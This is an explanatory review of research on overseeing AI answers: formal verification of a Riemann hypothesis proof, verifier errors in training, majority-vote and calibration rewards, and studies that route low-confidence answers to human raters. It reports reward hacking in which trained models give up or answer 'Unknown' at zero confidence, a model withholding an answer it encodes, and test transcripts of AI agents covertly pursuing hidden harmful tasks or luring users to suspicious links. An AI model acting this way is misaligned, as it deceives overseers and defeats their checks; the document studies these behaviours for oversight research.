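On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude. It is 17 million lines of Lean, which would take more than six months to read at one line per second without a break. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct one day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) noted that nobody yet understood the proof.

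The certification followed four criteria that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published nine days before the certification:

1. The formal statement is the right one. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had vetted it, so Alpöge could not have worded it to suit the proof.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and produced the same exported proof file.
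3. The code proves that statement. Volunteers put the Mathlib statement in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that it matched the theorem Alpöge had proved.
4. The proof is valid. Several checkers accepted the exported file, including some that third parties had written in other programming languages.

Sutherland (2026) also confirmed in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. This rules out a proof that simply assumes the hard part. Some of the proofs in Khaitan and colleagues' study assumed geometric facts, which people still had to judge.

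Sutherland ran these checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but nobody has to trust Claude's account of the results, because anyone can run the same programs. The kernel's result also didn't depend on how confident Claude was in the proof.

People still have to decide whether the formal statement means what they intended. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function lie on one line. If a faulty definition excluded every zero off that line, the statement would be trivially true and the kernel would accept a proof of it. Experts can agree in advance on the formal statement of a famous conjecture, but a new question needs a new formal statement, which someone has to compare with the original.

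Few questions outside mathematics and software can be put in a form that a verifier can check. Lean could check that "sotorasib targets G12C" follows from a list of premises about chemistry and clinical trials, but not whether the premises are true.

### Judging research proposals

Choosing which research to pursue is a task with no checker or answer key. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can choose between proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Holding these discussions and keeping only the judgments researchers felt strongly confident about raised agreement with other researchers from 53% to 68%. Some disagreements arose because someone had misread a proposal.

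Baig and colleagues then kept 92 pairs in which the scores differed by at least two points. They estimate that another researcher would prefer the same proposal 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose that proposal 60% of the time, and nearly all the others were close to the 50% expected from guessing. With so few pairs, each figure is uncertain by about 10 points, so even Fable 5's result is weak evidence of skill. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, newer models did no better than chance.

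A verdict that is right 60% of the time has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, about as weak as that of the models that checked their own maths. If a funder is 70% sure that one proposal is better and Fable 5 prefers the other, the funder should still be about 61% sure. If a second researcher disagreed, this would fall to about 41% and the funder should switch proposals, assuming the two people's errors are independent.

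The test may understate what models can do. A reader of *TASTE* objected on the forum LessWrong that the researchers seemed to have had only about ten minutes per proposal, and that Fable 5 used few tokens and could not search the web. Fable 5 also did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. When two proposals address the same question, models may give too much weight to how well each proposal answers it.

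Where no strong verifier exists, stronger models can help a weak judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of doing this on expert-level questions where two stronger models disagreed. In debate, each model defended its answer. In the other method, the models looked for the point that caused their disagreement and could change their answers. The weak judge was right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with debate.

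The judge usually accepts whatever the two models agree on, so it will usually be wrong when they settle on a wrong answer. Jiang and colleagues call this an "agreement trap". Their experiment begins with a disagreement, so it leaves out errors that both models make from the start. They also assume that the models are honest.

### How optimisation exploits verifier errors

Even a verifier that picks good answers can accept bad reasoning. Gupta and colleagues had other language models audit the 105 step-by-step arguments that their verifier had certified on GPQA. The auditors accepted only 61% to 68% of the arguments, depending on how their verdicts were combined, although 88% of the final answers were right. Some rejections may be the auditors' mistakes, because they saw a shortened version of each argument. Smaller auditors accepted about nine in ten, but agreed with one another no more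 than expected by chance.

The verifier could also add an assumption to make an argument work. Answers certified without added assumptions were right 96% of the time, compared with 78% for the rest.

Choosing the best of many answers makes rare verifier errors more common in the output. Suppose 1% of a model's answers are wrong but the verifier scores them higher than any right answer. Best-of-N will choose such an answer whenever the samples include one, which happens about 10% of the time with ten samples and 63% with 100. Drawing more samples can therefore lower accuracy.

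Training on a verifier's verdicts has a similar effect. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, study models that receive a reward whenever a verifier accepts their response. A program might pass all the available tests, for example, but fail on inputs that the tests leave out. If the verifier accepts a share p of responses, and a share q of those are wrong, then

share of responses that are right = p(1 − q)

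Suppose training raises p, the share of responses the verifier accepts, from 60% to 80%, while q, the share of accepted responses that are wrong, rises from 10% to 40%. The reward rises by a third, but the share of responses that are both accepted and right falls from 54% to 48%. This process can reinforce itself, because accepted errors have more influence on training as they become more common.

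The training record cannot show this. Moya and colleagues prove that the record would be the same whether every accepted response was right or some were wrong, because the verifier would give identical verdicts in both cases. This is the two-worlds argument with the verifier in place of the model. They also prove that no method that uses only the record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also risking the loss of right responses.

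The proposed remedy is to check whether some of the accepted responses are actually correct and use the results to correct the training. In an experiment with a language model, the reward rose while correctness fell, and the remedy reversed the decline. The audit requires someone who can tell whether an accepted response is right, and no such person is available for the hardest tasks.

### Uncertainty as a first filter

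Verification takes more compute than counting votes, so a natural way to combine them is to verify only the answers that look uncertain. Agrawal and colleagues called the checker only when the four samples disagreed. On GSM8K, 74% of the questions skipped the check. Checking every question with the fixed form would have raised the token overhead from 44% to 168%.

The filter saved much less on hard questions. On JEEBench, the samples agreed on only 78 of the 772 questions (10%), and 36 of those unanimous answers were wrong. The checker could only choose among the existing answers, so it could not have corrected these errors. A checker that could reject a unanimous answer could have sent them to a person, but the filter skipped the checker whenever the samples agreed.

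The filter does not improve accuracy by itself. Bahuguna tried 22 settings for stopping early, and none was meaningfully more accurate than full voting, so any gain in accuracy has to come from the verifier.

A filter also limits how many errors the verifier can catch. Suppose 1,000 answers contain 100 errors, of which 60 vary between samples and 40 are the same every time. An uncertainty score flags 300 answers, including 50 of the varying errors and none of the repeated ones. Even a perfect verifier would miss 50 errors if it checked only the flagged answers. A verifier that catches only 70% of errors would miss 30 if it checked all 1,000 answers, but it would have to check more than three times as many.

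The overseer could do less verification by checking only a random sample of the answers that the filter lets through. In this example, checking 140 of the 700 unflagged answers would find about ten of the 50 remaining errors. The other 40 would get through, but the overseer could estimate from the sample that about 7% of the unflagged answers were wrong, as long as the verifier did not make the same errors as the author model.

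## Experiments that train models on the signal

In most of the experiments so far, researchers measured a model's uncertainty without changing the model. Developers can also use uncertainty scores in training. They may reward a model for giving consistent answers because they have no graded ones, or reward it for calibration because they want confidence levels that people can rely on. In both cases, the model may learn to score well without answering more questions correctly.

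These experiments use reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a question, a program gives each one a reward, and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. If there is an answer key, the usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

### Rewarding agreement

Without an answer key, the program can treat the most common answer as correct and reward every sample that matches it. The average reward is then the agreement rate. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) state in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* that, on a single question, the probability of the model's most likely answer converges to 1 as training continues, whether that answer is right or wrong.

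Suppose a model names G12D as sotorasib's target 60% of the time and the correct G12C 40% of the time. In a vote over nine samples, G12D wins 73% of the time, so most updates make it more likely, and it then wins even more votes. By the end, the entropy has fallen from 0.67 to zero and the chance of a right answer from 40% to zero. Resampling could have exposed the error before training but no longer can, because every sample now gives G12D.

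Zhang, Yao and colleagues point out that a model could earn the full reward without attempting the questions, by answering "0" to every maths problem. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) observed a similar collapse when they used majority votes to train Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, on science questions. Its accuracy rose at first but collapsed after 500 steps, as the model converged on a single output. Among the models they first tested, only those with extra pretraining in mathematics benefited from the majority-vote reward. Rewarding self-certainty, a measure of how concentrated the model's token probabilities are, led to collapse in every setting.

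The outcome depends partly on what the model has already learned. Llama-3.2-3B gained little from majority-vote rewards until Rahman and colleagues trained it on solutions that included the reasoning. It gained more when they first trained it on another 52 billion tokens of mathematical text.

In *From the Inside Out*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) compared agreement with accuracy while training Qwen2.5-7B on questions from the 2024 AIME maths competition, once with majority votes as labels and once with the true answers. Agreement rose much faster with majority votes, but accuracy in that run levelled off at around step 125, after agreement had reached its ceiling. Accuracy rose from 7.5% to 22% with majority votes and to 63% with the true answers, though the 63% is inflated because the model was tested on the same questions whose answers it had trained on. Even so, an overseer who could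 see only the agreement rates would have wrongly judged the majority-vote run more successful.

### When wrong votes cancel out

Majority-vote training often works better than the argument about a single question suggests. In experiments by Zhang, Yao and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct reached 67.8% on MATH-500 with majority-vote rewards and 67.4% with a standard method that used true answers. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) suggest that this is because each training step combines the updates from many questions and applies the total to shared parameters. In their measurements, a question's own update accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question.

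The harm from wrong votes therefore depends on whether the errors on different questions push the parameters in the same direction. Suppose a batch has 256 questions, and the correct update for each contributes 0.15 units in a shared direction, for a total of about 38. Wrong votes on 64 questions each add an error of one unit. If these errors point in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel and their combined length is only about √64, or 8, but if they all point the same way, it is 64, which is larger than the correct signal.

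Wilson and colleagues found that the errors were almost unrelated. For five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, the average update from majority votes pointed in the same direction as the average update from true answers, within the margin of error. In the first batch for Qwen3-4B, the majority was wrong on 76 questions, yet the combined update made the right answer more likely on 82% of those questions.

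They also deliberately flipped some of the true rewards. Flipping 20% at random left the direction of the update intact, but flipping 20% based on answer length reduced the update's similarity to the correct direction from about 1 to 0.29. Flipping 31% this way made the update point slightly away from the correct direction.

Training on true answers still gave better results than training on majority votes. After 20 steps, the accuracy of a 64-sample vote on MATH-500 had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority-vote rewards and to 84.5% with true answers. Single-answer accuracy rose by 24 points with majority-vote rewards and 26 with true answers. Majority-vote training therefore mostly taught the model to give in one attempt the answer that a vote would have chosen.

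Agreement also became a worse guide to accuracy when models were trained with majority-vote rewards. On the training questions, the agreement rate started 9 points above accuracy. The gap grew to 15 points with majority-vote rewards but stayed at 9 to 10 points with rewards based on true answers. It grew even though the experiment was favourable to using agreement as a reward.

Differences in training conditions explain much of the conflict between this result and the collapses. Wilson and colleagues trained one model on mathematics, using 256 questions per step from a set of about 29,000, so 20 steps covered only a fraction of the set. Yang and colleagues trained repeatedly on a single year's competition questions, and Rahman and colleagues saw collapse after 500 steps on about a thousand questions. Wilson and colleagues expect errors to accumulate when training repeats questions or when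 many questions involve the same misconception. If so, rewarding agreement is least safe when a model makes the same error across samples, which resampling already fails to detect.

### Rewarding calibration

A scoring rule grades a stated probability once the outcome is known. It is called proper if stating the true probability gives the best expected score. The Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, is proper. Suppose a model's answer has a 70% chance of being right. If the model states 70%, its expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21. Stating 100% raises the penalty to 0.30, and stating 50% raises it to 0.25. In general, if p is the chance of being right and q is the stated confidence,

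expected penalty = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term does not depend on q, so the model does best by setting q equal to p. The absolute difference between confidence and outcome would not work as a penalty, because it would favor overconfidence. If a model had a 70% chance of being right, its average penalty would be 0.42 for stating 70% but only 0.30 for stating 100%.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, combined the Brier score with the usual reward for right answers. In their method, RLCR, the model reasons about the question, answers it, analyses its own uncertainty and states a confidence q. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

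R = c − (q − c)²

With calibrated confidence, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². An answer with a 70% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.49, and one with a 20% chance has 0.04. The model therefore gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right and by stating its confidence accurately.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. They removed none, one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer each question, to vary how much the model could know. They compared RLCR with training that rewarded only correctness, and tested both models on HotpotQA and six other question sets, including trivia, maths and science.

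| Source of confidence | AUROC, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | AUROC, other sets | Calibration error, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness-only model, stated confidence | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness-only model, probability of answer tokens | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Correctness-only model, separate trained classifier | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR model, stated confidence | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

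RLCR improved calibration with little loss of accuracy. The RLCR model got 62.1% of the HotpotQA questions right, compared with 63.0% for the correctness-only model, and it did slightly better than that model on the other datasets. Its advantage in ranking answers was less clear. On HotpotQA, the correctness-only model's token probabilities for its answers had a slightly higher AUROC than RLCR's stated confidence, although those probabilities were far too high. On the other datasets, RLCR ranked answers best, but its confidence was still off by 21 points on average. An overseer could use that confidence to decide which answers to check first, but not as the actual probability that an answer is correct.

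*Confidence Before Answering* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to state its confidence before it answered. The target confidence for each question was the share of the model's sampled answers that were correct, much as in the P(IK) method of Kadavath and colleagues. The training rewarded the confidence and the answer separately, so the model could not improve its calibration reward by changing its answer. Training only on maths reduced the calibration error of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct from 0.54 to 0.09 on maths and from 0.66 to 0.14 on factual questions. The confidence statement takes about ten tokens, so a system could send a question to a person before generating an answer.

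This kind of training can address errors that entropy misses. If a model gives the same wrong answer in every sample, its entropy is zero, but its target confidence is also zero because none of the samples is right. Training therefore pushes the model to report low confidence in an answer it always gives. But setting the target requires an answer key. On questions that nobody can grade, the overseer has to hope that the model's learned ability to recognise its errors carries over. The improvement on factual questions after training on maths is encouraging, though people already knew the answers to both sets of questions.

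### Rewards for giving up

A badly designed calibration reward can reward a model for deliberately answering wrongly. If the reward uses only the Brier score, an honest attempt at a question with a 30% chance of success receives an average penalty of 0.21. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence receives no penalty, because the confidence is exactly right. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this confidence reward hacking in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*.

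Adding a reward for correctness prevents it only if that reward is large enough relative to the calibration penalty. If the Brier penalty in RLCR is doubled, the expected reward for an honest attempt becomes

p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1)

This is negative whenever p is below 50%. At 30%, an honest attempt earns −0.12, while giving up with 0% confidence earns zero. Under the original RLCR reward, the same attempt earns 0.09, so trying is always worthwhile.

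Tan, Lin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with several rewards. The table shows its accuracy on a version of HotpotQA from which they had removed some of the source passages.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| RLCR with the Brier penalty doubled | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus a logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
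| Brier score alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The logarithmic score is also proper, but its penalty for confident errors has no upper limit. When it is added to the correctness reward at full weight, a model gets a higher expected reward by giving up on any question it has less than about a 65% chance of answering correctly. In some cases, the model replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Doubling the Brier penalty hardly changed accuracy on one set of maths problems but reduced it to almost zero on another.

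"Unknown" may be a useful reply when the model cannot answer, but the model may also stop trying on questions it would sometimes have got right. Calibration error does not reveal this, because a model that answers every question wrongly and always states 0% confidence is perfectly calibrated.

Tan, Lin and colleagues also designed rewards that penalise overconfidence more than underconfidence, or the reverse. The trained models' confidence mostly shifted in the intended direction. An overseer who minds missed errors more than unnecessary checks might prefer a cautious model, but caution can come with lower accuracy. On the easier questions in a set of hard maths problems, the most cautious reward gave 33% accuracy, compared with 53% for rewarding correctness alone, even though in theory the cautious reward gives the model no incentive to answer wrongly.

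### Confidence after ordinary post-training

Post-training can unintentionally change a model's confidence. *The Alignment Paradox* compares five base models with their instruction-tuned versions on 22,267 factual questions. It counts an error as confident if the answer's length-normalised probability is at least 95%. Confident errors were 10 to 35 times as common after post-training. They rose from 38 to 596 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 50 to 1,768 in Qwen3-8B.

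Part of the increase comes from higher confidence in general, since confident right answers also became more common. For an overseer who accepts every answer above the 95% threshold, the more important figure is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, which rose from 2.6% to 10.7% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 2.6% to 25.6% for Qwen3-8B. A threshold that worked on the base model would therefore be much less reliable after post-training.

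The chat format explains only some of this. Three of the instruction-tuned models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as their base versions when both received the same plain prompts. The paper attributes much of the increase to direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers and widens the gap between the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers. The training objective rewards a wider gap however wide it already is. A model that lacks the relevant knowledge can still widen the gap by becoming more certain.

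Most of these confident errors recur when the model is sampled again, so resampling rarely exposes them. The paper reports an AUROC for semantic entropy of 0.78 on base models and 0.51 on instruction-tuned ones. Instruction-tuned models do not always score this low. Farquhar and colleagues got 0.79 on models that included Llama 2 Chat, and *Why Don't You Know?* found 0.85 for Llama-3.3-70B. The lower sampling temperature of 0.7 may have contributed to the 0.51 result.

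Another test covered only answers above the 95% threshold, with 500 right and 500 wrong answers from each of two instruction-tuned models.

| Score | AUROC, Mistral-7B | AUROC, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Length-normalised probability | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Final-layer entropy | 0.69 | 0.73 |

Agreement between repeated answers was unlikely to work well here, because a model that gives an answer such a high probability will usually repeat it. Final-layer entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, without grouping them by meaning. It performed best, but only slightly better than the answer's own probability. Discarding the least certain fifth of confident answers by this measure raised accuracy from 74.6% to 77.7% for Mistral and from 73.8% to 79.3% for Qwen.

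The activations contained more information. Probes trained on confident right and wrong answers from versions of Mistral-7B had AUROCs of about 0.80 near the last layer, even after ten rounds of preference training. Right and wrong answers therefore still produced different activations after post-training, but training probes to detect the difference required graded examples.

The paper's remedy is to limit how far preference training can widen the gap. After eight passes over the training data, Mistral-7B made 1,559 confident errors with the limit and 2,409 without it. After a single pass, the limit reduced these errors by only 2.4%, so it mainly helps prevent damage from prolonged training.

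### Withheld answers

An uncertainty score cannot show whether a model could have given a better answer. Suppose a model's activations encode G12C as sotorasib's target, but the model was trained to answer G12D in a certain context. It might answer G12D with high probability in every sample, so the entropy of its sampled answers would be zero. Stated confidence and P(True) come from the same model, so the same training could make them misleading too. A probe might detect the conflict, but only if its training examples included similar conflicts.

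Researchers could reveal this kind of behaviour by comparing matched tasks. For example, they could give a model similar coding tasks under two stated purposes and check whether it did worse work under one of them. This comparison does not depend on how uncertain the model seems, but someone has to grade the work.

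## Experiments with human raters and readers

Most experiments so far have used an answer key or a grading program in place of a human overseer. A few studies use people. Some send the AI's least confident answers to human raters, and others show readers how uncertain the AI is and record how they respond.

### Routing fact-checks to people

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues tested routing at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from Gemini models' answers to users. The task was to decide whether each sentence was accurate, with labels from high-quality human raters as the answer key.

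The AI rater split each sentence into claims, searched the web for evidence, quoted the useful passages, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. Jain and colleagues ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted replies and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the agreement rate among the remaining replies. Because the verdicts came from a fixed list, they could be counted without grouping answers by meaning, which semantic entropy requires.

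The human raters came from Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants. Jain and colleagues screened them for general competence but not for skill at fact-checking. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote among about five of them was right 80.6% of the time. The AI was right 87.7% of the time.

The system accepted the AI's verdict if the AI's confidence was above 62%, and otherwise used the human majority. This rule sent 280 sentences to people. The last column of the table can be derived from the other two.

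| Accuracy | All 1,918 sentences | 280 sent to people | 1,638 left to the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7% | 60.5% | about 92% |
| Human majority alone | 80.6% | 71.3% | about 82% |
| Routing | 89.3% | 71.3% | about 92% |

On the 280 routed sentences, people were 10.8 percentage points more accurate than the AI and gave about 30 more correct verdicts. This raised accuracy across all 1,918 sentences by 1.6 points. Jain and colleagues picked the 62% threshold because it was among the best on these same sentences, so the gain is probably slightly inflated, though other thresholds below 74% also improved accuracy.

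The AI got about 236 sentences wrong, and routing sent only about 111 of these to people, who reviewed 280 sentences in all. The other 125 or so were sentences where the AI was confident, and nobody reviewed them. Even perfect raters would have raised total accuracy only to about 93.5%.

In a later round, raters also saw the AI's search results and the passages it had quoted, but not its reasoning, verdict or confidence. Their majority vote was right on 84.5% of the routed sentences, which raised the overall accuracy to 91.3%. Practice may explain part of this improvement, because the comparison was with the first round and people from earlier rounds could take part again. In a cleaner comparison, which used separate groups of raters over the same few days, seeing the evidence raised individual accuracy on the routed sentences from 69.3% to 73.3%.

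By the final round, unassisted raters had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set. Routing, at 90.3%, still beat the AI alone, but the evidence no longer made a detectable difference. The results therefore support routing more strongly than this kind of help.

### A wider set of tasks

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested routing on 1,886 questions from nine sources. The questions included graduate-level science, reading comprehension, facts that require a web search, and transcripts in which an AI assistant may be deceiving someone. In one set of transcripts, the assistant poses as a tutor while trying to get the user to click a suspicious link, run unreadable code or find a researcher's email address. The rater has to say whether the assistant's behaviour is suspicious.

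OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times and stated its confidence each time. Xu and colleagues averaged the confidence stated with the most common answer, then adjusted that average using graded questions. They also tried agreement and semantic entropy, but the adjusted stated confidence had the best Brier score.

Xu and colleagues left out one set of questions because the AI got 98% of them right. On the remaining 952 test questions, the AI was right 68.9% of the time, and a majority of three people was right 49.9% of the time. The best routing rules reached 69.3%, which is four more correct answers than the AI alone. Xu and colleagues estimate that their study had only a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect this small, so the result is compatible with no gain.

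People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so perfect routing could have reached about 78% accuracy. The AI's confidence was not a useful guide to which questions these were. On the three deception sets, every confidence measure had an AUROC of about 0.5. One of these sets, SHADE-Arena, contains transcripts of AI agents doing routine office work, and some of the agents also carry out a hidden harmful task. GPT-5-mini misjudged about 40% of the transcripts while remaining highly confident.

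People and the AI noticed different things in the deception transcripts. In the tutoring conversations, people caught attempts to coax out a researcher's email address, while the AI caught suspicious links. A rule that routed cases by type of threat might have used this difference, but a rule that routed them by confidence could not.

Xu and colleagues also compared two methods meant to help raters with the questions on which the AI was least confident, 122 of which were in the test set. In top-2 assistance, raters saw the AI's two most likely answers with a brief explanation of each. In subtask delegation, the AI broke a question into smaller ones, answered them, and asked the rater to answer any on which its confidence was below 80%. It then combined all the answers into a final one.

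| 122 questions with low AI confidence | Individual accuracy | Majority-vote accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | – | 37.7% |
| People without help | 28.4% | 35.2% |
| People with top-2 assistance | 38.3% | 38.5% |
| Subtask delegation | 26.3% | 29.5% |

By majority vote, people with top-2 assistance answered one more question correctly than the AI. The assistance raised individual accuracy by 17.4 points on questions the AI got right, but by only 5.3 points on those it got wrong, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance (following the AI when it is wrong), but the term doesn't quite fit, because assisted raters did no worse on the AI's errors than people without help. Still, raters who mainly adopt the AI's correct answers add little to a system that already has those answers.

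Subtask delegation helped with reading comprehension and web searches, where a question splits naturally into parts. It failed on all 17 deception transcripts. The AI broke a conversation about gardening into questions about gardening, so nobody was asked whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously.

### What happens to human corrections

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, October 2026) reported a larger follow-up with 3,957 questions. Many of its questions resemble oversight work, such as deciding whether a household robot should carry out a plan or whether a chatbot's last message is deceptive. Rishub Jain, a first author of the Google DeepMind study, led both this study and the one by Xu and colleagues, so the three studies are not fully independent.

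The researchers looked for tasks on which both models and people make mistakes. Panels of three people were right 62.5% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 65.3% of the time. The panel was right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of the questions, and the reverse was true on 15.5%. Shi and colleagues write the accuracy of a routed system as

accuracy = P(AI right) + P(routed, people right, AI wrong) − P(routed, people wrong, AI right)

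The second term counts the errors that people correct, and the third counts the correct answers that people replace with wrong ones. Sending a random half of the questions to people would correct errors on about 6.4% of all questions and introduce errors on about 7.8%, lowering accuracy by 1.4 points. Perfect routing would make only the corrections and reach 78.0% accuracy.

The routers they tested fell far short of perfect routing. On the test questions, choosing whichever answer had the higher confidence raised accuracy from 67.0% for Sonnet alone to 67.9%, while perfect routing would have reached 79.1%. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, calibration method and type of rater. On average, the best routing rule for each combination was 0.3 percentage points less accurate than the better of the two sources, even though they chose the rule using its test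 results.

In some of the missed corrections, the AI had repeated its error in every sample. On unsafe robot plans, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer in all five samples to 39 questions that people had answered correctly. A router that used agreement among the samples as its confidence measure kept Sonnet's answer to all 39.

The researchers also had a language model read each question and decide who should answer it, using rules based on the patterns that Xu and colleagues found. This did no better than having the AI answer every question.

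Shi and colleagues changed top-2 assistance to reduce over-reliance. Raters saw up to three possible answers in random order, without the AI's confidence. Overall accuracy hardly changed, falling from 62.5% to 61.7%, but this average conceals two large changes:

- On questions that Sonnet got wrong, the panels' accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%, a loss of about 220 corrections.
- On questions that Sonnet got right, it rose by 7.3 points, or about 190 questions.

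The assisted panels were almost as accurate as before but much less useful for catching Sonnet's errors. A revised form of subtask delegation raised overall accuracy to 64.5%, but accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8% on the questions that its AI model, Gemini 3 Flash, got wrong.

The assistance may not have caused these changes, because it is unclear from the study's records whether raters were randomly assigned to it. The assistants also could not search the web, while the AI models they were compared with could do so on the factual questions. Poor suggestions may explain why accuracy was 26 points lower with top-3 assistance on the questions that require a search. But raters also missed correct answers that were listed. On the set of deceptive messages, when Sonnet's first choice was wrong and another listed answer was right, only 11% of the raters who chose a listed answer picked the right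 one.

Unassisted people's errors were less correlated with a model's errors (0.41) than Sonnet's and Gemini's errors were with each other (0.60). Perfect routing between Sonnet and people would have answered 79.1% of the test questions correctly, compared with 74.9% for perfect routing between the two models. A less accurate person can therefore offer more potential corrections than a more accurate model, provided the person answers before seeing the model's answer.

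### Where people beat the machine

The studies by Jain and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues reach different conclusions mainly because people were better than the AI on the routed questions in the first study but not, overall, in the second. The gain from routing is

gain = share of questions routed × (people's accuracy on them − AI's accuracy on them)

The table applies this to the Google DeepMind study and to the low-confidence questions in the second study. The middle row covers only the web-search questions.

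| Questions sent to people | Human majority | AI | Change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues: 280 of 1,918 | 71.3% | 60.5% | +30 |
| Xu and colleagues, web search: 20 of 180 | 45.0% | 30.0% | +3 |
| Xu and colleagues, all tasks: 122 of 952 | 35.2% | 37.7% | −3 |

On the web-search questions, routing raised accuracy from 86.7% to 88.3%, about as much as in the Google DeepMind study. A gain of three questions is weak evidence by itself, but Shi and colleagues also found a gain on this kind of question. In their study, Sonnet answered 81.2% correctly, people 80.4%, and the best router 86.2%. An ordinary person can look up a fact well even when an AI struggles to.

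The other low-confidence questions were often hard for people too. On 11 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test written by academic experts, neither the AI nor the human majority got any right. Sending those questions to the same people would use up their time without correcting any answers. Specialists might have done much better, but all the raters were lay people recruited online. Xu and colleagues also let the raters use other AI tools, as long as they did not rely on these tools exclusively, which may have made some human answers less independent.

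Before routing questions to people, an overseer needs to know how accurate the AI is when its confidence is low and how accurate people are on the same questions. Measuring either requires graded examples. A calibration set can guarantee a certain rate of human agreement with the verdicts the AI keeps, but it can't guarantee that people will do better than the AI on the questions it passes to them.

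### Showing raters a verdict and a confidence level

An uncertainty score can also be shown directly to the person making the decision. Jain and colleagues showed separate groups of about 72 raters different parts of the AI's fact-check and compared them with a group that saw none of it. The table summarises the results for seven of these displays on the 280 low-confidence sentences. "Better" and "worse" mean a statistically significant difference from the unassisted group.

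| What raters saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | no clear change | no clear change |
| Search results and quoted evidence | better | no clear change |
| Verdict | better | no clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | better | worse |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | better | worse |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | better | worse |
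| Two opposing fact-checks | no clear change | no clear change |

When the AI was right, raters who saw the evidence, reasoning and verdict were right about 86% of the time, compared with 71% for those who saw none of these. This advantage disappeared on sentences the AI got wrong. Search results with quoted evidence were the only display that significantly improved overall accuracy.

The AI's confidence never exceeded 62% on these sentences, and the display showed the percentage next to a label of low, medium or high. Raters who saw a verdict with such modest confidence still made errors by following it. Jain and colleagues had told them that the percentage was roughly the chance that the AI's verdict was right, and had warned them in several places that the information could be misleading.

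The experiment does not show that the confidence level itself made raters less accurate. Raters who saw only the verdict also did somewhat worse when the AI was wrong, but not significantly, and the researchers did not report a direct test of the difference between the two displays. In the final round, however, more practised raters who saw the full fact-check, including its verdict and confidence level, were significantly less accurate than those who worked alone.

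Two opposing fact-checks, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not, neither helped nor hurt the raters. Jain and colleagues suggest that the raters may have ignored them.

### Displays for medical questions

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested whether it helps to show readers where the uncertainty lies in an AI's answer. They gave people with no medical occupation eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions, and analysed the results of the 192 who passed the screening and attention checks. GPT-4o-mini had written a response to each question in advance, answering four correctly and four incorrectly. Participants could follow links in the response or search the web before giving their own answer.

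A quarter of the participants saw only the response. The others saw one of three displays:

- **A score for the whole response.** A bar showed the uncertainty that the model had stated as a percentage.
- **A score for each step.** A diagram linked the main claim to arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage.
- **Highlighted words.** A darker red background marked words to which the model had given a lower probability.

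| | No display | Whole response | Steps | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0% |
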